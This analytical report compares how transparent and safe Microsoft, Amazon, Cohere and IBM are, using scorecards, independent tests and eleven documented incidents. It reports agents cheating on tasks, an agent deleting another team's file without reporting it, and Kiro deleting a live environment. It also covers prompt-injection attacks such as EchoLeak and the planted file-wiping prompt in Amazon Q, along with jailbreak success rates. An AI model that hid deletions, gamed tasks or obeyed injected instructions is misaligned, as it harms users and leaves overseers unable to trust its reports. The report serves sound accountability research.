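If a developer lacked information because another company held it, Wan and colleagues generally gave it the point for saying so and naming that company. They also generally gave the point if the developer made clear that a contract prevented disclosure. Writer got full marks for its disclosures about usage, and IBM got 80%, yet both said that they lacked information from their customers about how much people used their models and for what. No company in the index published detailed figures on usage. The rule is fair to developers, but it means that a high transparency score is compatible with the lower-visibility explanation, because IBM can disclose everything it knows and still not know about a failure inside a bank.

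Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers give developers a reason to be open. A company that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know about training data and safety tests before it buys. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the earlier results. In 2023, Amazon and AI21 Labs already sold to businesses, yet they scored 12 and 25, both far below average, while Meta came first among the companies that appear in all three editions. The questions have changed a lot since 2023, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the reversal suggests that openness depends more on each company's decisions than on who its customers are.

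### Agents sold to businesses

A developer can document a model thoroughly but say very little about the products it builds on that model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information about 30 agents available at the end of 2025. Thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks, 12 were chat assistants that could also use tools, and five operated a web browser or a device. The index covers 45 facts about each agent, eight of them on safety, such as whether anyone outside the company had tested it.

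Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 66% of the safety entries on business agents, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. Each agent had eight safety entries, so on average about five were blank for a business agent and three and a half for a chat assistant.

This comparison is between products, not companies, and the business group includes platforms from OpenAI and Google as well as Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI published a detailed system card for ChatGPT Agent, which was available to any subscriber. For AgentKit, its tool for companies building their own agents, it offered optional safeguards but published little information about built-in ones. OpenAI was more open about the product it sold to consumers, as the lower-visibility explanation predicts.

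IBM's record is also uneven. It scored 95 out of 100 for transparency about its Granite model, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop an agent that is running on its watsonx platform. The most thorough and consistent safety reporting came from four large companies: Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Sellers of business agents mostly treat safety as legal compliance and data security, which are also the focus of the standard contracts. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, has data protection certificates and says outside testers have tried to break into its Breeze agents, but it has not published the tests' methods or results. The sellers of seven of the 13 business platforms let customers set up safeguards but don't mention isolating the agent from other systems. Customers have to decide which safeguards they need, often without being able to inspect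 the model.

Business agents are not obviously safer than other agents. Several of the business platforms let an agent start work unsupervised when an email arrives or a database changes. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for three of the 13 business agents (from Microsoft, Google and ServiceNow) and five of the other 17. With so few agents, there is no real difference between those rates (23% and 29%). If business agents were much safer, we would expect a larger gap, especially as their makers disclose less. But the index doesn't adjust for how many people use each product or how serious the problems were.

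### Why the scores disagree

IBM has the highest transparency score in the index's history and an average score on the White House commitments, but it has no safety framework of the kind it promised in Seoul. These results are compatible because a company can disclose a lot about how it built a model without publishing a policy on catastrophic risks.

Google and Meta also rank in a different order on the two scorecards. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google because Meta's framework explains in more detail how a disaster might happen, while Google's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute's experts gave Google a C and Meta a D+. They considered safety research, test results, protection for whistleblowers and the companies' handling of incidents, as well as the frameworks. A company with a carefully written policy can therefore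 do well on the first scorecard and badly on the second.

In the formula for recorded lapses, Stelling and colleagues' scores mainly correspond to N, the number of promises a company could break. They support the fewer-promises explanation for Cohere and, to a lesser extent, for Amazon and Microsoft. Wang and colleagues' scores are closer to q, the chance of breaking a promise, but they also depend on how much a company publishes. The transparency index measures only disclosure. It is evidence against the simple version of the lower-visibility explanation, in which all developers that sell to businesses are secretive. The gaps in the agent index, however, support a narrower version about products.

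The Future of Life Institute's grades come closest to measuring conduct. They could help test the lower-risk explanation if they covered Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft.

Anthropic's results make it harder to blame low scores on the business model. The company earns most of its revenue from businesses and has customers similar to Cohere's, yet it ranks first for its framework and its expert grade and second on the White House commitments. Its results are much closer to OpenAI's than to Cohere's.

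### The companies that nobody graded

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. Its July 2026 index covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It leaves out Cohere, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, as did the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), which graded eight companies that December.

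The institute says it chooses companies that have released the most capable models, or that did so in the past and are still investing in new ones. For the July edition, it used the 11 April rankings from Arena, a public leaderboard. It also includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which is probably why Mistral is included. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten.

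The rule leaves out most developers that sell mainly to businesses, though it doesn't mention customers and there is a good case for watching the most capable models most closely. It also takes no account of how widely a company distributes other developers' models, which is a large part of what Amazon and Microsoft do. Amazon could qualify for a later edition if Ergo ranks highly enough.

Stelling and colleagues scored only companies that had published a framework, so a company could avoid a low score by breaking its promise to publish one. They name six companies that had failed to publish one, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had not published one either, but it is neither on that list nor among the 12 companies they scored, so a reader would not learn of its failure.

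Refusing to cooperate with the transparency index also had different consequences for different companies. xAI did not submit a report, but Wan and colleagues scored it anyway because its models were at the technical frontier, and it tied for last place. Cohere and Microsoft also declined, but they received no score, and their refusals appear in a line in the methods section. Fame can't be the whole reason for the difference, since Microsoft is far better known than xAI.

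These choices can affect v, the chance that a lapse becomes public. The Future of Life Institute's index is the only one of the four main scorecards that systematically considers incidents. In 2026 it added an indicator for serious incidents and how the company responded. The index also gets a lot of press, and the institute lists the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters among the outlets that covered its December edition.

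The July edition reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered this as a story about the world's largest AI companies and named the same four. Microsoft has made a similar promise and revised its framework in the same period, but the institute's experts did not assess whether that revision strengthened or weakened the promise.

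## Independent tests of the models

When a tester gives every developer's model the same prompts, a company's fame can't change its score. Publicity can still influence which models researchers test.

Shared tests also stop developers from choosing their own questions. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited research that had counted 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, only 12 of which had been used on leading models by March 2024. It added that developers generally reported results on a narrow set of benchmarks, which varied between companies.

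The lower-risk explanation could mean that these companies' models refuse harmful requests more reliably, that they are too weak to do severe harm, or that people use them where a failure hurts fewer people. Most independent tests measure refusals.

### What the newest tests measure

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, launched a safety index of 56 models on 1 December 2026. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public evaluations with its own test of whether users can get around a model's refusals. The score also rewards models for answering harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. Refusals of harmful requests count for more. If they counted double, for example, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 93, and a model that refused everything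 would score 67.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters, as a determined attacker could. Under this rule, a tester would judge Amazon's Ergo without the filters that a bank using it through Bedrock would have. The rule makes sense for measuring misuse, but it can make an open model look less safe than it is in typical business use.

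Microsoft and Nvidia helped write the list of business risks behind the index, and AI21 Labs supported the work. But the first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons. It omits data privacy and leaves malicious use of an agent's tools to a later version, though these are probably the failures that worry a bank most.

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety firm Gray Swan, launched on the same day. It comes closer to business use because some of its 17 benchmarks test agents. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. In one, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

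Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were at the other end of the ranking, with 50.9% and 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic have very different customers, so customer type doesn't explain this ranking.

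The ranking was different for indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a document or web page that it reads. Google's newest models were among the most resistant. Attackers who had up to 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time against a model from Nvidia, which also sells mainly to businesses. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

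### How Amazon's models did

Of the four companies, Amazon has the most detailed independent test results. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells networking and security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts designed to get past its refusals. They also held 1,456 longer conversations, about 97 per model, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against eight of the models.

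| Model | Single prompts | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |

Nova Micro and Nova Lite did worse on single prompts than any other model in the study. Nova 2 Lite also did badly on single prompts, but it had the lowest failure rate of all 15 models in longer conversations. Its lead of 3.3 percentage points over Claude Opus 4.5 in those conversations could be due to chance. With an average of 466 attacks per model, the margin of error is about 3.8 points, and the real margin is probably wider because attacks within the same conversation aren't independent.

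The two columns aren't directly comparable because the prompts were different and, in the longer conversations, Conley and Chang counted attacks rather than conversations. The figures therefore don't show that Nova models become safer when an attacker persists.

Nova Micro and Nova Lite, both small models from 2024, did much worse than small models from other developers. In longer conversations, attacks succeeded 13% of the time against GPT-5.4 Nano and 14% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, less than half the rate for either of the older Nova models. Comparing these two Nova models with 2026 flagships is a little unfair because they are smaller and older.

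Amazon seems to have improved. Nova 2 Lite beat its predecessor by a wide margin on both measures. One possible reason is that Amazon worked with Chatterbox Labs, a testing firm now owned by Red Hat, while building the Nova 2 models. *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, describes frequent tests that began with early versions, when faults are presumably easier to fix. Staff from both companies wrote it, so it is evidence of effort but not an independent check.

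A model can also have a high failure rate without helping anyone build a weapon. Across the 15 models, single prompts succeeded most often at producing hate speech (28%), profanity (26%) and specialised advice (23%). Profanity from a bank's internal assistant, for example, is embarrassing but not very dangerous.

These results give little support to the idea that enterprise-focused developers build models that refuse more reliably. Amazon and Anthropic are both enterprise-focused, yet they were at opposite ends of the single-prompt results. In longer conversations, Amazon's average failure rate was 23%, compared with 13% for Anthropic and 18% for OpenAI. Google and xAI had much higher rates than Amazon.

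There is less evidence about Microsoft's models. An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models included Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports that attack success rates ranged from 26% against Google's model to about 93%, so attacks on Phi-4 must have succeeded at least a quarter of the time. But Phi-4 does not answer most questions in Copilot, Microsoft's main AI product, so this result is weak evidence of how Copilot would perform.

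### Which models the testers choose

Cisco also runs a public leaderboard, which in August 2026 listed 107 models, including five from Amazon's Nova family, three Cohere Command models and three versions of Phi-4. It included none of IBM's Granite models or Microsoft's MAI models. The newest Cohere entry was Command A, from March 2025, although the leaderboard included models as recent as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. Earlier that year, an engineer who blogs as pinishv noted in *Cisco LLM Security Leaderboard* that Anthropic held seven of the top ten places.

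Other testers left out the four companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. In BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, a November 2026 test of hacking ability, none of the 31 configurations used a model from the four companies.

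| Test | Models | From Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere or IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's leaderboard | 107 | 5 Amazon, 3 Microsoft, 3 Cohere |
| Conley and Chang | 15 | 3 Amazon |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | 4 | None |
| BB Arena | 31 configurations | None |

Gray Swan's front page in early December featured models from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, and Faisal's article on the results didn't name a model from any of the four companies either.

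Some of these gaps have good explanations. Conley and Chang covered only closed models, which ruled out Phi-4 and Command A. Testers with small budgets have good reason to start with the most capable models, since those could do the most damage. But the gaps still lower v, the chance that a lapse becomes public. If a Cohere model's safeguards could have been broken for $50, FAR.AI's leaderboard could not have shown it.

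Attention from testers can also improve a company's reputation. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered the Gray Swan results under a headline that credited OpenAI and Anthropic with models far less likely to cheat. Cohere was not included in the test, so it could not have received that credit.

### Whether the models are too weak to do severe harm

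A model that can't plan a cyberattack can't help with one, even if it is willing to answer. In BB Arena, Claude Opus 5 broke into 22 of 100 practice systems and completed every step of the attack, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company, completed none.

This version of the lower-risk explanation is most plausible for IBM, whose Granite models are nowhere near the frontier. It is fairly plausible for Cohere, whose Command A was well behind the leading models by late 2026, and less plausible for Amazon. On Amazon's private coding test, Ergo scored about 20 points below Claude Opus 5.5, so it trails the leaders but is still a strong model. Ergo scored 100% on SvelteBench, a small hobby test of web programming, but so did 38 other models, so the test is too easy to measure how close Ergo is to the best.

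A model that is weak overall can still be strong in one dangerous area. In Amazon's tests, for example, Nova 2 Lite did much better on virology than on hacking.

The limits of Microsoft's and Amazon's own models matter even less for Copilot and Bedrock, because many of their customers use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which are among the most capable.

The refusal results are also harder to interpret because models differ in general ability. Conley and Chang cite research showing that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with ability. A small model may therefore do badly on a refusal test partly because it fails to recognise a disguised request, even though its answer would be of little use to an attacker. Nova Micro's 65% failure rate probably overstates how dangerous it is.

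However, a less able model is more likely to make ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a contract or sending a payment to the wrong account. For open-weight models such as Ergo, Command A and Phi-4, ability matters more than refusals, because people who download a model can retrain it to stop refusing. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* raises the same concern about open models in general.

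### Consumer and business settings

The same model can do more harm to some users than to others. People talk to companion chatbots as friends or partners, and someone who is lonely or suicidal may have intimate conversations with one for months. Some users are children. Cohere and IBM have little exposure to this kind of harm, while Amazon and Microsoft have more through Alexa and the consumer version of Copilot.

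Business users are also easier to supervise. A bank can log which employee typed each prompt and dismiss anyone who tries to misuse the system. Very few of its staff will ask for help with a weapon, so a model that fails many refusal tests may cause no trouble there for years.

But a single failure in a business can affect far more people. Suppose a consumer chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day and seriously harms the user in one in a million, or 10 people a day. A bank's agent with the same failure rate carries out 100,000 tasks a day, so it fails about once every ten days. If each failure exposes the records of 1,000 clients, it harms an average of 100 people a day. The agent has a hundredth as many failures as the chatbot but harms ten times as many people, so a list that counts incidents would make it look much safer than it is.

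The harms aren't equally serious. A leaked account balance is much less bad than a suicide, and a bank can often reverse a mistaken payment. But an agent that misconfigures a telephone network could cut off emergency calls for a whole city. In a defence ministry, a wrong answer could contribute to a decision to use force, and the people harmed would have no contract with the developer or the ministry and might never learn that AI was involved.

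Agents add a risk specific to work, because they can act on a harmful request before refusing it. Arena, whose leaderboard helped decide which developers the Future of Life Institute graded, published its first safety ranking of agents on 3 December. It gave 15 open-weight models 735 harmful requests taken from real conversations and ran each request five times in an environment without internet access. According to ifeng's report (2026), the models complied in about 15% of runs and at least once in five tries for 28.8% of requests. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after taking a first step. A late refusal is harmless in a chat, but an agent with access to a company's email may already have sent the message.

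If every run had an independent 15% chance of compliance, at least one of five tries would have succeeded for about 56% of requests. The actual figure was about half that, so the failures must cluster in particular models and requests. Business customers can therefore find many of the weak spots by testing an agent before they use it.

The business setting probably reduces the number of failures, and it keeps Cohere and IBM away from some of the worst harms to individuals. Whether it reduces total harm is much less clear, especially as banks and governments give agents more authority.

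### What the scores leave out

Conley and Chang tested models without the filters and instructions that a customer would normally add. A company that buys a Nova model through Bedrock can block whole topics with AWS's Guardrails, so its staff may never see the failures in the table. Even without filters, turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, halved its failure rate in longer conversations.

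Some customers want fewer refusals. A security firm may need a model that writes attack code to test its clients' defences, and an insurer needs one that will discuss injuries frankly. In 2025, Cohere let its API customers choose a strict safety mode, which avoided topics such as violence and sex, choose a more permissive one that depended on context, or turn the safety mode off. A score for Cohere's Command A therefore applies to only one setting, which a particular customer may not use. A low refusal rate may also reflect a deliberate choice by the developer, although that is a weak justification when the request concerns a weapon.

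According to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon recorded what people typed into its own Nova website, which it did not do on Bedrock. It could therefore look up what had happened after a bad answer on the website.

Refusal tests also can't show whether a company keeps its promises. Even if IBM's Granite models topped every leaderboard, that would not make up for IBM's missing safety framework.

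## Documented failures in products sold to businesses

A model can do well in a test and still be part of a product that leaks emails or deletes the wrong system. Eleven cases involving Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere between 2022 and 2026 give some idea of how such failures become public. They can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many other failures stayed private or how often the products worked properly. Most of the cases involve failed safeguards, and few involve broken public promises.

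### Microsoft's trial of GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. The test included results from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft ran the test without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies had set up a year earlier to review powerful models before their first release.

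Users were the first to notice Bing's chatbot behaving strangely. One complained on Microsoft's public forum in November 2022, according to Fortune (2023), months before the chatbot became notorious for telling a newspaper columnist that it loved him. Users could not tell which model they were talking to or whether anyone had approved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, said the safety board learned of the trial from reports that Bing was acting oddly, then did nothing to stop a wider launch. One member of OpenAI's board of directors heard about the trial from an employee, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation covered by Windows Central.

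The lack of approval did not become public until about 19 months after the forum complaint. In an October 2023 response to the British government, Microsoft (2023) described the joint board and wrote that it had reviewed GPT-4. The board had done so before the eventual launch, but not before the trial in India.

After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo made the story public in a June 2024 New York Times article by Roose (2024). A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the trial had used an OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he confirmed Kokotajlo's account and said the board had approved the tests afterwards. He didn't describe any other change. The NZ Herald republished the article's first version, which contains only the denial.

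Roose's article was mainly about recklessness at OpenAI, so someone compiling a list of lapses could easily have attributed this one to OpenAI. Bing is also a consumer product. If Microsoft had run the same trial in a bank's internal search tool, the complaint would probably have gone to the bank's IT department instead of a public forum.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching a user's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw that let an attacker exploit this just by sending an email. Copilot could then reveal confidential data without the user clicking anything. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak and described it as the first "zero-click" vulnerability found in an AI product, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

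Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, about five months after reporting them. Security researchers usually keep a flaw secret until the developer has fixed it, to stop attackers from using the details, so the delay is not evidence of a cover-up.

Microsoft thanked Aim Labs, confirmed the flaw and rated it "critical", its top severity level, with a score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything, SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports. Outsiders couldn't check whether anyone had exploited it because only Microsoft and its customers had the relevant records. Customers might have started by checking Copilot's audit log, but that log also had a fault.

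### Missing entries in Copilot's audit log

An audit log records who opened which file and when. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, who works for the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without adding an entry to the audit log. He then found that a user could make this happen on purpose. An employee planning to join a competitor, for example, could have read sensitive files without being logged.

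Korman reported the fault to Microsoft, which told him in early August that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. He later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier after finding it himself, but that this had evidently not been enough to get it fixed.

Microsoft told Korman in a call on 14 August that it had no plans to disclose the problem, according to his account in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Korman is the main source for what Microsoft told him, and his employer sells security products. But Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), written by independent specialists, also describes the gap and the fix.

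Microsoft gave Korman two reasons for not assigning the flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It first said that it issued these numbers when customers had to take action, but EchoLeak had received one even though customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft then said that it had rated the audit log flaw "important", not "critical". Korman agreed that this followed Microsoft's policy but thought the policy was wrong. Under that policy, Microsoft's own severity rating can determine whether a flaw it fixes without customer action enters the public record.

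The fix did not show customers whether their earlier logs were complete. A hospital may need those logs to show who has seen a patient's records, and a company investigating a leak could have wrongly concluded that nobody had used Copilot to open the leaked file. The fault made other failures harder to notice. It also weakens the argument that businesses catch more faults because they keep good records, since Copilot's customers depended on Microsoft for those records.

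### Copilot and confidential emails

Organisations can label emails as confidential and set rules to stop software from processing them. In January 2026, customers found that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders anyway. Sent messages often quote earlier ones, so the fault could also have affected emails users had received.

Customers discovered on 21 January that Copilot was reading confidential emails, according to Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*. The problem became widely known about four weeks later. The entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), is dated 18 February. The fault may be older, since CPO Magazine noted that it was unclear when Copilot began reading the emails and that Microsoft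 had been gradually extending Copilot Chat to business customers since September 2025.

Microsoft informed the customers affected. In an advisory quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, it blamed "a code issue" for Copilot's handling of the labels. CPO Magazine reported that Microsoft described the error as a "non-issue". The folders would normally belong to the person using Copilot, so the fault probably exposed less than EchoLeak could have. But a company may have good reasons to keep certain emails away from any AI system, and Microsoft had sold it a control meant to do that.

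Microsoft began to release a fix in stages on 10 February, almost three weeks after customers found the bug. CPO Magazine warned that the bug could have affected confidential emails from before 20 February.

Microsoft was more open with its customers about this fault than about the audit log. It also had less choice, because customers had found the fault themselves and would have expected an answer.

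### An Israeli military unit's use of Azure

In the most serious of the eleven cases, Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

The Guardian exposed the project on 6 August 2025 in a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call. Unit 8200 had used the database since 2022, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Microsoft blocks access to cloud services for Israel's Intelligence Unit 8200*, so the project had stayed private for about three years. The investigation also found that the collaboration began after Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander in 2021, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report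 says*. It found that the unit stored up to 8,000 terabytes of data in the Netherlands, which would be more than 130 million hours of recordings if it were all audio at a megabyte a minute.

According to SC Media, the Associated Press had also reported that Israel's defence ministry used Azure to store intelligence, translate communications and support AI systems linked to airstrikes in Gaza.

Microsoft announced a review nine days after the Guardian's article. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting and had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft had told the ministry of its decision, and it published Smith's message as *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Smith thanked the Guardian and said its sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer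 privacy commitments".

This directly supports the lower-visibility explanation, because a senior executive was saying that promises to a customer had limited what the company could find out. But privacy can explain only part of the delay. Smith said that during the review Microsoft examined its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and never looked at the ministry's content. Those records included evidence of how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and of its use of AI services. Microsoft could have examined them earlier without breaking its promises to the customer, but it may have had no reason to do so before the Guardian's reporting.

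Microsoft's decision may not have ended the surveillance. The unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's first article, well before Microsoft disabled any services. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services, according to an extract from the Guardian published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon and the Israeli military did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including on cybersecurity. A second review by outsiders was still under way in late September.

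### A tampered release of Amazon's coding assistant

Amazon Q Developer is an assistant for programmers, available as an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. In July 2025 a hacker added a prompt to the extension's code with instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon then included the prompt in an official release.

According to *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025), mbgsec's copy of an article by the security news site BleepingComputer, the hacker added the code on 13 July and Amazon unknowingly released it on 17 July. Outside security researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July, and Amazon released a clean version the next day. The tampered release was available for about six days before the problem became public.

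404 Media broke the news on the morning of 23 July in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The hacker told the site they wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater". They had deliberately made the code defective to see whether Amazon would publicly admit its poor security, as SC Media also reported.

That evening, AWS published a bulletin titled *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The original text described an "attempted" code change and said that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users". Two days later, AWS revised the bulletin to say that it had distributed the malicious code to users, but that a syntax error had stopped the code from running. It told customers to remove the tampered version. Both versions of the bulletin are consistent with nobody losing any files, but a customer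 who read only the original might not have realised that the code was on their computer.

The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* criticised AWS for not warning customers sooner, and quoted a former AWS manager who considered the poor communication worse than the malicious code. How fair the criticism is depends on when AWS first knew of the problem. If it learned only on 23 July, as BleepingComputer reported, the delay lasted only hours.

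AWS replaced the stolen credentials, which had given the hacker more access than they should have, and withdrew the tampered version from distribution.

Researchers have continued to find flaws in Amazon's coding tools. Posts on Embrace The Red, a security blog, described how a malicious file could lead Q Developer to run commands without a person's approval. AWS acknowledged the problem in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin published that October, after the posts had made it public. In June 2026, AWS announced two more flaws in the software behind Q Developer in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026). One could let a malicious project run commands if a user opened it and agreed to trust it. AWS fixed this flaw in a new version and wrote that it had found the flaw itself, but didn't say how long it had known.

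### Kiro and the AWS interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use to track their cloud spending. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was down for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

Amazon's staff knew about the interruption at once and wrote an internal report on its cause. Amazon did not publish the report, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes. Kiro's part in the interruption became public in early 2026, when four people familiar with the matter spoke to the Financial Times. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, describes the newspaper's sources as Amazon employees.

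Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected a single service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a slightly different answer, that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

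Amazon and the Financial Times may both be right about the December interruption. Someone gave Kiro too much access, and Kiro then used that access destructively. Amazon argued that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem, but a person about to delete a working system can stop and ask a colleague. The main safeguard Amazon added was mandatory review by another engineer before anyone gets access to a live system, which suggests that it thought a second opinion would have helped.

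The dispute continued in March, when Amazon staff met to discuss a series of other incidents. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor, but someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said that AI was involved in only one of the incidents and hadn't caused it. The deletion doesn't prove Amazon wrong, since the first draft could have been mistaken, but outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the full investigation.

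### Cohere

In April 2026, CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, warned of a flaw in Terrarium, an open-source tool from Cohere. Terrarium is a sandbox, a closed environment where customers can run code written by users or AI models without risk to other systems. The flaw let code escape from the sandbox and take control of the surrounding software. From there, an attacker might have been able to reach other services, including databases. OSV's entry *CVE-2026-5752* (2026) lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, the same as EchoLeak's, though far fewer organisations probably used Terrarium than Copilot.

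Jeremy Brown, an outside researcher, found the flaw in Cohere's Terrarium with the help of AI. It isn't clear how long he or Cohere knew about it before a public record appeared on 14 April. Claw Times, a minor outlet, reported early on that Cohere was no longer actively maintaining Terrarium and that CERT/CC had been unable to arrange a patch with the company (*Cohere Terrarium Sandbox Escape (CVE-2026-5752, CVSS 9.3) Enables Root Code Execution*). By 24 April, when CERT/CC revised its warning, Cohere had released a patch. It then closed the project, and users were to get a notice telling them to install the final version or switch to another tool.

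Brown could examine Terrarium because Cohere had published its code, but he would have needed Cohere or a customer to give him access to examine Cohere's North platform. As AI makes it easier to search for flaws, outsiders will probably find more of them in open software, but they may scrutinize private installations much less.

Cohere also faces a lawsuit from a group of news and magazine publishers, including Condé Nast. They accuse it of copying their articles and producing summaries so detailed that people don't need to read the originals. They also say that Cohere's Command models invented articles and attributed them to the publishers. An invented article is closer to a failed safeguard than the alleged copying, since it could mislead readers about what a publisher has reported.

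Cohere asked a federal court in New York to dismiss much of the case, but Judge Colleen McMahon refused in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Condé Nast Copyright Lawsuit Over Cohere’s AI Training Advances* (2025). The publishers had made plausible claims about both the summaries and the invented articles, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025). At this stage, a judge decides only whether the accusations would support a legal claim if true, so the court has not found that Cohere did anything wrong.

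The publishers had gathered their examples by using Command themselves. They told the court that "the record of infringement using Command is not visible to third parties", and McMahon repeated the point in her ruling, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Cohere loses its partial motion to dismiss* (2025). The ruling also discussed whether it mattered that the publishers had allegedly broken Cohere's terms of use to collect this evidence. If the case continues, the publishers may be able to obtain Cohere's records of how customers used the models.

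These two cases came from two targeted web searches, one for the Terrarium flaw and one for the lawsuit. There was no open-ended search of news coverage, so the short list is very weak evidence that Cohere has had few failures. The search also did not systematically cover the period after June 2026 for any of the three companies.

### Whether the companies broke public promises

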